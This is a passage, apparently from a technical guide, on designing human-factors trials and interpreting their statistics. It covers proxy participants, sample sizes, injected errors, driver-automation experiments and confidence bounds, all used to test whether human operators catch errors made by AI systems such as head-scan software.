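How much training participants receive can matter as much as who they are. GAMA recommends enough instruction before the test to rule out lack of training as a cause of errors, without drawing attention to the failure the crew will face. This is reasonable for airline pilots, who must qualify on an aircraft before flying passengers in it. The FDA wants participants to receive roughly the same training as real users, and none if most real users will get little or none. Because people forget, it also recommends a gap between training and testing, which may be an hour or more than a day. The FDA's approach is safer for most AI systems.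 For example, a participant who has just spent a morning with the manufacturer's trainer should not represent a temporary radiologist who is given a login and no training.

| | GAMA (aircraft) | FDA (medical devices) | O'Hara and Wachtel (nuclear control rooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Three to five crews | At least 15 people from each distinct population | Whole crews that vary in relevant ways |
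| Less able operators | Some pilots near the minimum hours | People across the range of relevant abilities | A range of experience, not just senior operators |
| Exclusions | Pilots who helped with the design or test plan | Employees, with rare exceptions | Designers, earlier participants, crews picked for being good |
| Training | Enough to rule out lack of training as a cause | Similar to real training, followed by a gap | Very similar to real training |

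The differences partly reflect how strictly each industry screens its operators. The operators of many AI systems are screened more like users of medical devices than like aircraft crews, so testing these systems with only five crews' worth of people would be hard to justify.

O'Hara and Wachtel warn that a representative sample may stop being representative if the operator population changes after the test, for example because the employer lowers its entry requirements.

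### Stand-ins for operators who are hard to find

When testers can't recruit the real operators, they sometimes use proxy participants, who resemble those operators in relevant ways. The FDA is generally reluctant to accept proxies, according to *Substituting Proxy Participants for Actual Intended Users in Human Factors Validation Testing* (Min, 2025), written for Emergo by UL, a consultancy that advises on such tests. A manufacturer has to explain why the real users are so hard to recruit, document its efforts to find them, and show that the proxies are comparable. Evidence of those efforts might include how many recruitment firms it approached, in how many cities, and how many declined.

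One of Min's examples is a device for people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually diagnosed in people in their sixties or seventies. Older patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease could take their place in tests. Both groups may use oxygen and attend rehabilitation, so they are likely to have similar experience.

Another of Min's examples is less convincing. Min suggests people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, as proxies for people with multiple sclerosis. Both conditions can cause numbness or tingling, but Min's description of multiple sclerosis also includes vision problems and poor coordination, which are missing from the description of fibromyalgia. The substitution might work for a device that requires little more than a firm grip. If users have to read a small screen, the proxies could all pass a test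 that many people with multiple sclerosis would fail.

Min suggests comparing the proxies with real users from an earlier, smaller study. This is better than comparing them on age and education. But if that study had only five real users, chosen at random, there is a 59% chance that it included nobody from the slowest tenth of users. The two groups could then look alike because both lacked the people most likely to have trouble.

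Proxies mislead most when they are more able than the people they replace. O'Hara and Wachtel call engineers and instructors inappropriate surrogates for plant operators. An engineer who knows how the plant works may work out what an alarm means when an operator would not understand it. A software company makes the same mistake if it uses its own programmers to test whether customers can supervise a coding agent. GAMA, by contrast, accepts that test pilots with a lot of airline experience can sometimes replace airline pilots, though it prefers current airline pilots for certification tests.

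A test with overqualified proxies can still rule out a bad design, as best-case response times from simulators can. But if the proxies succeed, it remains unknown whether ordinary operators would too. Computer-simulated users have the same weakness when they outperform people, as the simulated patients did in the chatbot study by Bean and colleagues.

### Why small samples still find design faults

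A test with only five people can reveal common problems, but even a test with 15 will probably miss rare ones. If a confusing button misleads one user in three, a test with five people has an 87% chance of showing the problem at least once. If a fault affects one user in a hundred, a test with 15 people has only a 14% chance of showing it.

The FDA's case for 15 participants rests on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner. Sixty people with varied computer experience used one piece of software, and Faulkner drew 100 samples of each size from the results to see what share of the known problems each sample found. Samples of five found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average only to 99%.

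These percentages come from a single program, and they count only the problems that the 60 people encountered. The FDA warns that sample-size formulas rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as every user being equally likely to run into a given problem. It settles on 15 participants as a practical minimum.

One failure can be enough to justify a change if the testers can find its cause. In a hypothetical case from the FDA's guidance, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. They explain afterwards that the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again. It can see that the screen should change without knowing whether the error would have happened in 5% or 25% of hospitals. If a design is quick to alter, Emergo by UL suggests several rounds with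 smaller samples, so the manufacturer can check each correction before the final test.

When people supervise an AI system, some errors may have no design fix, such as when a radiologist looks carefully at a scan and still misses a faint bleed that the software also missed. The hospital then needs to know how often this happens, and a test with 15 participants can give only a rough estimate. The FDA describes validation as mainly qualitative and does not intend it to measure how often errors occur, so a manufacturer that reports "15 out of 15 succeeded" as a reliable success rate is misusing the test.

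### Trials with inexperienced operators

Some developers of medical AI have deliberately tested their systems with beginners. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. The trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Existing clinic staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after four hours of training. The system could give a result for about 96% of patients. It correctly identified 87% of those who had more than mild disease and 91% of those who did not.

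This is good evidence that beginners with that training and camera can take usable photographs in clinics like those in the trial. It is weaker evidence for clinics with poor lighting or slow internet connections, which caused problems for a different eye-screening system in Thailand. The trial also didn't test whether clinic staff would catch a wrong diagnosis, because that was not their job.

*Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use* (Narang et al., 2021) tested software that guides the user in moving an ultrasound probe to get a clear view of the heart. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience each scanned 30 patients. Specialists judged the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 237 of the 240 patients, and the size of the right ventricle in 222.

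The study had 240 patients but only eight nurses, so it is a small test of operators. Even if the developers had picked the nurses at random, there would be a 43% chance that none came from the weakest tenth of all nurses. The left ventricle result is still reassuring about those eight, because with only three failures in total, no nurse can have failed on more than 3 of her 30 patients. But the 18 failures on the right ventricle could have been spread evenly or have come mostly from one nurse.

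A similar trial of lung ultrasound, *Artificial Intelligence–Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu and colleagues, 2025), covered 176 patients at four sites. A health professional who was not an expert in lung ultrasound scanned each patient with AI guidance, and an expert scanned the same patient without it. About 98% of the non-experts' scans were good enough for diagnosis, not significantly different from the experts' result. Because both groups scanned the same patients, easier cases can't explain how well the non-experts did.

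Neither ultrasound trial had a group of beginners working without AI, so the results can't separate the effect of the software from that of the training. Both trials also measured image quality, and a good image can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. The trials support a limit such as "nurses with this training may take the scans". Showing that the same nurses would notice wrong guidance would require a trial in which the guidance was sometimes wrong.

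## Designing trials of how operators handle AI errors

To measure how often operators miss AI errors, testers have to supply the errors themselves. They also decide how often errors appear and how much participants know beforehand, and a careless choice can make poor supervision look good.

*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a presentation from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, distinguishes tests of the AI model, of its integration into a larger system, of its use by people ("human systems integration") and of its performance in realistic missions ("operational testing"). Human systems integration testing evaluates how well the AI helps people understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. Testers could evaluate all of this without the AI ever making a mistake. Operational testing tests the system against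 realistic adversaries, who would try to cause mistakes, preferably when the operators are busiest. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, when a design is cheaper to change. Trials with injected errors are worth running at both stages.

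### Choosing the scenarios

Every high-ranking claim about operators needs at least one scenario that could refute it. For the head-scan software, that means including scans that show a bleed but that the software marked clear. The trial also needs plenty of correct outputs so testers can count how often operators wrongly override the software.

A scenario should include every effect the failure has on the operator, which Boeing's simulator sessions did not. With AI agents, the operator often sees too little. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, describes an agent that ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. One component reads the trial's requirements correctly and another retrieves the right enrolment records, but the hand-off between them omits each hospital's current capacity. The ranking looks plausible,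 and a reviewer who sees only the ranking cannot tell that it is wrong.

Burugupalli and colleagues count oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. Testers can check the first of these before recruiting anyone. They remove the capacity data at the hand-off, as a real fault would, and look at what reaches the reviewer's screen. If nothing on it could reveal the omission, no participant can pass, and the developer should fix the interface before paying for a trial. (*VITAL* applies the framework to four example uses and does not measure how many errors reviewers catch.)

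### Injecting errors that resemble real ones

The safest errors to use in a trial are those recorded from the AI system itself. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which the car drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend. The researchers first drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla with driver assistance along a winding country road, recorded the cars' paths and warnings, and programmed the simulator from the recordings.

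Errors that testers invent tend to be easier to catch than the software's real ones. Suppose testers take old scans with bleeds and mark them clear, and 60% of these bleeds are obvious and 40% are faint. If radiologists catch 95% of the obvious bleeds and half of the faint ones, they catch 77% overall. But the software rarely misses an obvious bleed. If 90% of the bleeds it misses are faint, the same radiologists would catch only about 55% of them.

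Real errors are also a biased sample, because only those that somebody noticed are on record. A hospital that collects only the software's misses that its radiologists reported will test them on the kind of error they already catch. It should also search for patients whose bleeds were discovered after the software and the radiologist had both passed their scans as clear.

### Training and waiting

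Participants should receive about as much training as real users and then have time to forget some of it, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. The content of the training also matters, because a trainer who explains an hour before the test that the software sometimes misses faint bleeds has told participants what to look for.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) is a technical report on designing experiments about drivers taking back control from an automated system. It cites some studies in which drivers' knowledge of the system affected how well they took over, and others in which instructions had little effect. Drivers also arrive with ideas about the system from the news, the manual or the car dealer, so ISO suggests a questionnaire to find out what they already believe.

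According to ISO, a short period of use can help drivers understand a system's limits, but a longer one with few or no failures can lead them to trust it too much. A trial held the day after training therefore measures roughly how operators behave on their first day at work, when they are probably most careful. If the main danger comes after six uneventful weeks, participants need a period of similar use before the test.

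### Making rare errors happen often enough

Real AI errors are rare and unexpected, but a trial needs many of them in a short time. If an AI system were wrong in 1% of cases and each session covered 60 cases, more than half of the sessions would contain no errors. Testers could make the AI wrong in 20% of cases, but participants would soon expect errors, and people catch a larger share of common targets than of rare ones.

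To keep participants from expecting errors, testers can start with a long period without any, so that participants come to rely on the system before it fails. This takes time, since half an hour of driving may yield only a few seconds of useful data. Testers can instead give each participant a single error, which they won't have learned to expect. But every error then needs a new participant, and testers can't tell from one failure whether that person is a weak operator or had a bad moment. Researchers often combine the two methods. Testers can also plant errors in live work, where operators are busy and have real duties.

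The table compares what it would take to observe 100 errors, using invented but plausible figures:

| Design | Needed for 100 errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 20% of cases | 500 cases, or 9 sessions | Participants expect errors |
| Errors in 1% of cases | 10,000 cases, or 167 sessions | Time and money |
| One surprise per person after a lead-in | 100 people | One result per person |
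| One planted error per 200 cases of live work | 20,000 cases, or a month's work for 20 people | Risk and disruption to real work |

Anthropic could give each of its testers a single planted command because online sessions cost little and approving the command did no harm. Planting errors in a hospital's live work is harder. The scan must belong to an invented patient, somebody has to intercept the radiologist's phone call, and at five minutes a scan, 100 planted scans take more than eight hours of radiologists' time away from real patients. The radiologists should also know that planted scans exist, which may make them more alert than usual.

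If participants meet several errors, testers should report responses to the first one separately. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster the second time, so an average over five errors would mostly reflect how people respond after practice.

### The Volvo experiments

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) surprised drivers after a long period of reliable automation. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel on a Swedish test track while the car steered itself and kept its distance from the car in front almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved, revealing a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

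In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. Their car braked for an obstacle by itself. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds straight at least once. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared, and only one steered before the car braked.

In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, and drivers who looked away too much received reminders. One group read a two-page manual. The rest attended a half-hour class, where they learned that the car did not detect objects in the road and watched a video of what to do. Most took the class between a day and two weeks before the drive. Half of those who attended the class also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

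| Group | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, hands free | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Class, hands free | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Class, hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Total | 76 | 21 (28%) |

The differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter still crashed. Victor and colleagues describe those drivers as crashing with their eyes on the obstacle. This is true of all five who crashed in the manual group, who looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. But in the groups that took the class, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away during those seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. Inattention therefore explains some of the crashes, but not most.

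The drivers said they had expected the car to act. Those who crashed rated their trust in its ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. The researchers asked for the ratings after the event, so some drivers may have been justifying what they had done. Still, half an hour of faultless driving seems to have influenced them more than what they were told plainly in class, that the car would not avoid such an object.

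The manual group was also used to test whether one failure prepares people for the next. Halfway through the drive, each driver's car drifted into the neighbouring lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag, a rate no lower than in the groups that had seen no earlier failure. With so few drivers, this doesn't contradict the practice effect that Zhang and colleagues found, but it suggests that practice with one kind of error may not help with another.

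### The comparison with manual driving

No one in the Volvo experiments drove without automation, so the experiments can't show how many drivers would have hit the obstacle anyway. Wiggerich made that comparison in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, a study for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. "Level 2" means that the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises and stays responsible. Wiggerich recruited 39 members of the public with no experience of such systems and randomly assigned 20 to use Tesla's Autopilot and 19 to drive the same model of car manually.

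The participants believed they were judging the comfort of a Tesla. In it, they followed another car round a track for about 30 minutes at up to 60 kilometres an hour. An assistant waited with a crash target hidden in a tent. On the last lap, the assistant put the target in the lane, and the car in front swerved about a second before it would have hit the target. The Tesla's emergency braking could not prevent a collision at that distance without the driver's help.

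| | Autopilot (20 drivers) | Manual (19 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the target | 3 | 0 |
| Came within 1 second of hitting it | About half | None |
| Smallest time to collision, on average | 1.26 seconds | 3.79 seconds |
| Response rated dangerous by the experimenter | 20% | 0% |

The time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the target if it kept its current speed and course. The collisions alone are weak evidence, because all three would have happened in the Autopilot group about one time in eight even if Autopilot made no difference. The difference in time to collision is much too large to be luck, so testers should record how narrowly people succeed as well as whether they do.

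Drivers in both groups had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The target came into view several seconds before the car in front swerved, and many manual drivers used that time to slow down or drop back. Some changed lane before the car in front did. Most Autopilot drivers instead waited for the system to deal with the target or warn them.

Part of the difference between the groups may come from the set-up. Autopilot began at its closest following distance, and none of its drivers changed it, while manual drivers chose their own. Wiggerich points out that an Autopilot driver who wanted to drop back had to press a button several times or brake and lose the assistance. That is a real feature of using the system, but the study can't separate the effects of misplaced trust from those of a short following distance and an awkward control. The experimenter who rated the responses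 sat in the car and knew which group each driver was in, although a second rater working from video largely agreed.

The manual group also showed that ordinary drivers could handle the situation. Without that group, the manufacturer could have argued that nobody could have avoided the target.

### What to measure

A count of crashes or missed errors doesn't show where the operator's response failed. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the video of the 76 Volvo drivers who had to avoid the obstacle themselves and noted when each first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to when they responded. A manufacturer with these results would know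 not to rely on a steering-wheel sensor.

Operators can also react quickly but badly. ISO cites a study by Zeeb and colleagues in which reading or watching a video did not delay drivers in grasping the wheel but made their steering worse afterwards. Testers therefore need at least five measures: whether the operator noticed the error, how soon they acted, whether the action was right, whether they returned the situation to normal, and how hard they had to work. Researchers often measure workload with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, which operators must either interrupt the task to fill in or answer from memory afterwards.

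Averages can hide failures in these measures too. Wiggerich required in advance that each group's average time to collision exceed 1 second, and the Autopilot group passed even though half of its drivers were below 1 second. One driver's time of 6.3 seconds had raised the average from almost exactly 1 second. Wiggerich suggests using the median or the lowest quarter of drivers instead. The lowest quarter is the better choice for a safety limit.

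### Mode confusion

Operators sometimes fail to act because they are wrong about what the system is doing. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Dutch research organisation TNO, defines mode confusion as a mismatch between the user's understanding of a system and reality. The mismatch can come from misreading what the system is doing, not knowing how it works, or not realising what its behaviour means for safety.

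In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a study of people travelling together in a Tesla, an experimenter asked the driver to turn Autopilot back on. The driver said they thought it was already on, but they had switched it off before a series of bends. In another on-road study that van der Ploeg and colleagues describe, drivers often discovered such mistakes only when the researchers pointed them out or the car did something unexpected.

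Mode confusion is hard to measure because its effects look like those of tiredness or distraction. Van der Ploeg and colleagues review questionnaires, response times, eye-tracking and other methods, and conclude that none is enough on its own. They describe a combined method that tests what people know about the system and records what they do with it. A trial can also create the confusion directly by having the system switch to a lower level of assistance with only its normal signal. Researchers then time how long the operator takes to notice. The same test would suit a coding agent that asks permission in some modes and not in others.

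### Watched participants and artificial surroundings

People who know that someone is watching may pay more attention than they would at work. Wiggerich's cover story hid the purpose of the test, but participants could still tell it was a test because an experimenter sat in the passenger seat. Being in a test can also make people less careful. Some of the Volvo drivers who hit the garbage bag said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the bag probably wasn't dangerous.

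Testers can look for both effects by comparing behavior in the trial with records of everyday operation. If radiologists normally spend five minutes on a scan and take seven in the trial, the trial probably overstates how many errors they would catch. Testers can make the same comparison using drivers' glances or the time coding-agent users take to give approval.

Realistic surroundings usually restrict the errors that testers can safely inject. Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested drivers on public highways in Phoenix, Arizona, for *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. A BMW safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, once with a warning and later without one. All 20 drivers regained control. The 18 whose videos survived reacted within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. They reacted more slowly without a warning, even though they had already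 experienced one drift.

For safety reasons, the safety driver caused a drift only when the road around the car was clear and the participant was attentive. The result therefore supports the claim that attentive drivers can correct a sudden drift, as Witt and colleagues say, but not a claim about everyone who will use the system. After the drive, some participants said the car was responsible for the driving, and a driver who believes that may not stay attentive for long.

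Researchers can put a soft target in front of an inattentive driver on a test track, or let the driver hit a virtual pedestrian in a simulator. But participants in a simulator know that they can't be hurt, and ISO notes that people become drowsy faster in simulators than on real roads, so a simulator may exaggerate the effect of a long drive.

Comparisons between two conditions carry over from simulators to real vehicles better than absolute figures do. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers using assistance made their first manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision than manual drivers, as they did in Wiggerich's track study. A simulator is therefore a reasonable way to find out which of two warnings works better, but a poor basis for deciding that eight seconds of warning is enough, unless the testers have run some of the same scenarios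 on a track and found similar times. Track results have a similar limit, and Victor and colleagues say they can't tell precisely whether results like theirs would appear in everyday driving.

### A protocol for the head-scan software

The hospital with the head-scan software can now test its revised claim that, with up to six scans ahead in the queue, radiologists on the night rota will phone through at least 90% of the bleeds the software marks clear, each within 43 minutes. As before, the figures are invented.

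1. All 40 people on the rota take part, in one session each.
2. The hospital finds 20 archived scans with bleeds that the software really missed, including some that came to light only later. It uses each scan in two sessions, so that one unusual scan can't decide the result.
3. Permanent staff attend the normal 20-minute introduction, then use the software on archived worklists for two weeks. Temporary staff get a login and a one-page guide, as they would at work.
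4. Each session lasts four hours, at night, with 40 archived scans and phone calls at scripted times. Participants agree to a test of night working that may include unusual events, and learn its full purpose afterwards.
5. The software misses nothing in the first two hours. Then a scan with a missed bleed arrives with six others ahead of it and no alert.
6. The testers record when the radiologist opens the scan, reports the bleed and phones, whether the report is correct, how many correct outputs the radiologist overrides, and how long the rest of the queue takes to clear. Afterwards the radiologist rates the workload and says whether they suspected a planted scan.
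7. Twenty radiologists from another hospital work through the same cases without the software. If they find bleeds that the rota misses, the software is probably part of the problem. If they miss the same ones, the scans are hard to read, but the misses still count against the claim.

To pass, a radiologist must phone about the right bleed in time, so one who finds it but phones after 50 minutes fails. Before the first session, the hospital sets the overall pass criterion at no more than one failure among the 40. If radiologists failed on 10% of such bleeds, the chance of meeting that criterion would be about 8%. If they failed on only 2%, it would be 81%.

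If there are two or more failures, the hospital has to change something, perhaps by adding a second reader, and test again. By then everyone on the rota will know about the planted bleeds, so the second trial will be easier to pass even if the change didn't help. The hospital would do better to try the scenario and any likely fixes on outside radiologists first, and to test the final design on its own rota while the radiologists there still don't know about the planted bleeds.

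## What the test results allow one to claim

If all 40 radiologists on the invented night rota report the missed bleed by phone in time, the hospital still can't claim that they never fail. A group whose members fail one time in 50 would get a perfect score in 45% of trials. The hospital can only rule out failure rates high enough to make a perfect score very unlikely.

### When every participant succeeds

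Suppose that a share p of all operators would succeed, and that testers pick n participants at random and test each of them once. The chance that everyone succeeds is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. If this chance is below 5%, statisticians usually reject p as too low to explain the result. The 95% lower bound is the success rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

95% lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

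| Participants, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 40 | 93% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The 95% in the name means that testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it above the true success rate in at most 5% of trials. A complete claim therefore gives both the method's confidence level and the minimum share of operators who can do the task, such as "with 95% confidence, at least 86% of drivers can do this".

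All five of GAMA's crews could succeed even if 45% of crews in general would fail with the same design, and all 15 of the FDA's users could succeed even if nearly one in five users would fail. The 20 successes out of 20 in the motorway trial by Witt and colleagues support a claim that the success rate is at least 86%, but only for attentive drivers with a clear road around them.

A 5% risk of claiming too much may be too high. Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, suggest that 1% or even 0.1% might suit vehicle safety better, because the error would put unsafe systems on the road. At 1%, 20 successes out of 20 support only the claim that at least 79% of operators would succeed. Claiming 95% takes 90 participants who all succeed, instead of 59.

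Failures raise the numbers further. The table shows how many participants each claim needs at 95% confidence:

| Success rate claimed | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The hospital wants to claim a 90% success rate and has decided to allow one failure among its 40 radiologists. This criterion is slightly too lenient, because one failure in 40 supports a claim of only 89% at the usual 95% confidence. Supporting 90% would take six more people, but the 40 are its whole rota. The hospital could allow no failures, but then a group of radiologists with a true failure rate of only 2% would pass the trial 45% of the time instead of 81%. Or it could keep the criterion and claim 90% with 92% confidence. Either option is defensible if the hospital chooses before it sees the results.

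### The 20-out-of-20 rule

European carmakers have used this arithmetic for years. PReVENT, an industry project partly funded by the European Commission, wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009) for driver assistance systems. *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions* (Weitzel, 2013) explains the code's rule for tests with ordinary drivers. If all 20 drivers tested keep control when the system does something it shouldn't, the manufacturer may infer that at least 85% of drivers would. The code accepts this for C2, one of the controllability classes in ISO 26262, the standard on electrical and electronic failures in cars.

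The rule is slightly stricter than it needs to be. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), by BMW researchers, shows with a binomial calculation that 19 out of 19 is enough. The researchers suggest that the standard requires 20 because it was based on a two-tailed test, which splits the 5% between surprisingly good and surprisingly bad results. But that test would require 23 participants, so the 20 may be 19 rounded up.

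The article also shows how easily people confuse the share of a sample with the share of a population. Under US guidelines on driver distraction, a display passes if 21 of 24 participants keep their glances within the limits. That is 87.5% of the sample, but it only supports the claim that about 71% of drivers would do so.

If 1,000 drivers a year experience the failure, a perfect score under the 20-out-of-20 rule can't rule out that about 140 of them would lose control. It also doesn't show whether those drivers would be a random mixture or nearly all over 75. Weitzel notes that ISO 26262 assumes a driver in good condition, so the test leaves out drowsiness and alcohol. Each test covers only one failure in one situation, and the manufacturer has to repeat it for each new system specification.

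Good designs often fail the test, too:

| Drivers who could really keep control | Chance of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A manufacturer whose system is controllable for 95% of drivers will fail the test nearly two times in three. It will then be tempted to find a reason to exclude the driver who failed, or to test ten more people and hope for 29 out of 30. The BMW researchers advise against adding participants after a failure. Suppose a manufacturer starts with 20 participants, adds ten after one or two failures, and adds another ten if there are then two failures in total, stopping as soon as its results support an 85% claim under the table above. A design that exactly 85% of drivers can control would pass 8% of the time instead of 4%. The researchers recommend planning for 59 participants from the start, which supports the 85% claim even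 with four failures.

Testing several limits and keeping the most generous one that passes causes a similar problem. If a hospital runs separate trials of five queue lengths that are all unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. The calculation has to account for choosing among several limits. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) does this for rules about which work an AI system may complete without a person. Its guarantee that the chosen rule meets a quality standard holds even when an organisation uses the same pilot data to approve candidate rules and to pick the one that automates the most work. The paper defines quality as an expert's assessment of the output, so the method would still need measurements of operators before it could support a limit on them.

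PReVENT also lets manufacturers avoid the arithmetic, because it accepts an expert panel's verdict or a recommendation from the team that developed the system, as well as a test with ordinary drivers, as final proof of controllability. EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research council, published a successor code for automated driving that likewise allows sign-off based on tests with customers, expert assessments or both. The newer code is better on who the drivers are, since it has manufacturers check whether the sample is representative and whether an elderly or unwell driver could cope with a failure. But its section on controllability gives no sample size.

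### Averages that hide a weak group

A lower bound on the success rate is a bound on an average over all operators. Suppose that 80% of operators catch 95% of the AI system's errors and the other 20% catch 60% (invented figures). If they all handle the same number of cases, the average is:

(0.80 × 95%) + (0.20 × 60%) = 88%

An organisation could truthfully claim that its operators catch at least 85% of errors on average, even if they catch far fewer on some shifts. If the weaker fifth of operators are the temporary staff who cover Sunday nights, an error in a patient's scan has a 40% chance of being missed on those nights, compared with 5% when the other operators are working.

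Testing more participants won't reveal the problem if the testers report only the overall average. With 10,000 randomly chosen participants, they would know the average of 88% very precisely but still not know the success rate on Sunday nights. The testers have to calculate the rate for each group, and each group needs enough people. A random sample of 20 would contain about four of the weaker operators, and if all four succeeded, the lower bound on their group's success rate would be 47%.

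The FDA advises testing 15 people from each distinct population. This would help, but testers can only separate groups they have thought of. If the weaker fifth are people who learned on a different version of the software, and nobody recorded that, the testers will learn only that some participants did badly.

### Setting a time budget from a spread

To set a time budget, testers need to know how long the slow operators take. As an invented example, suppose that response times are log-normally distributed, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 in their natural logarithms. A budget of four seconds would then be too short for about 17% of responses, although it may seem comfortable to a designer who looks only at the average of 2.8 seconds.

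To check, the designer takes the logarithm of 4 ÷ 2.5, which is 0.47, and divides it by 0.5. Four seconds is therefore 0.94 standard deviations above the median, and about 17% of operators are slower than that. To find the budget that covers a chosen share of operators, the designer works backwards:

time budget = median × e^(z × log standard deviation)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that covers the chosen share, 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. Covering 95% of operators takes 5.7 seconds and covering 99% takes 8.0. The difference, about 2.3 seconds, is more than the designer's original margin.

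This calculation assumes that the designer knows the median and the spread exactly. A trial only estimates them, and an unlucky sample can make operators look faster or more alike than they are. A tolerance limit allows for this. It is a value that covers at least a stated share of the population with a stated confidence. If a trial happened to produce the median and spread above, the tolerance limits at 95% confidence would be:

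| Participants | Time to cover 95% of operators | Time to cover 99% of operators |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.3 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| 50 | 7.0 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 100 | 6.6 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| Whole population known | 5.7 seconds | 8.0 seconds |

So a manufacturer that tests few people has to allow more time, which gives it a reason to test more.

Testers who distrust the log-normal curve can use the slowest time in the trial instead. With 59 participants, the chance that all of them come from the fastest 95% of operators is just under 5%, so testers can be 95% confident that the slowest time covers at least 95% of operators. With 20 participants, they can claim only that it covers at least 86%, at the same confidence level. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, but it depends on a single result, which testers will be tempted to dismiss as an outlier.

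None of these methods helps if timing stops when the driver first moves the wheel. Westerhuis and colleagues cite simulator research in which drivers' control of the car was worst 10 to 20 seconds after they took over and could take up to a minute to settle.

### Why ten trials on one person are not ten people

Recruiting people is expensive, so testers often give each participant several trials. If 20 people do ten trials each and all 200 are successes, the formula for the lower bound seems to support a claim that the success rate is at least 98.5%.

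The formula assumes independent results, and results from the same person are not independent. Someone who misses the first faint bleed is more likely than others to miss the next. The within-person correlation measures this. It is 0 if a person's results are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if each person either always succeeds or always fails. At 1, the testers learn nothing after each person's first trial. Between these extremes, a standard formula gives the number of independent trials that would estimate the average equally well:

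effective trials = (people × trials each) ÷ (1 + (trials each − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, a value invented for illustration, the 200 results are equivalent to about 36 independent trials (200 ÷ 5.5). For 36 trials, the formula gives a lower bound of roughly 92%, well below 98.5%.

| Design (200 results each) | Effective trials at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 20 people, 10 trials each | 36 |
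| 40 people, 5 trials each | 67 |
| 100 people, 2 trials each | 133 |
| 200 people, 1 trial each | 200 |

Giving each person more trials soon stops helping. Even with 100 trials each, the 20 people would provide less information than 40 independent trials. A test in which everyone succeeds every time gives no information about the correlation between one person's trials, so testers need an estimate from earlier work or a cautious guess.

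Repeated trials are still the only way to learn about an individual. The hospital's trial can support a claim about the rota as a whole, but it can't certify any one radiologist, because each faces only one missed bleed. A single success gives a lower bound of 5% on that person's catch rate. To claim that a particular radiologist catches 95% of such bleeds, the hospital would have to see that radiologist catch 59 in a row.

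Research on people working with AI often reports large numbers of results. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) analyses 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model, but they come from only 145 people and 20 models. The paper states that the pairings are not independent, because each person and each model appears in many of them. A reader who saw only the figure of 4,000 would greatly overestimate how much the study can show about people in general.

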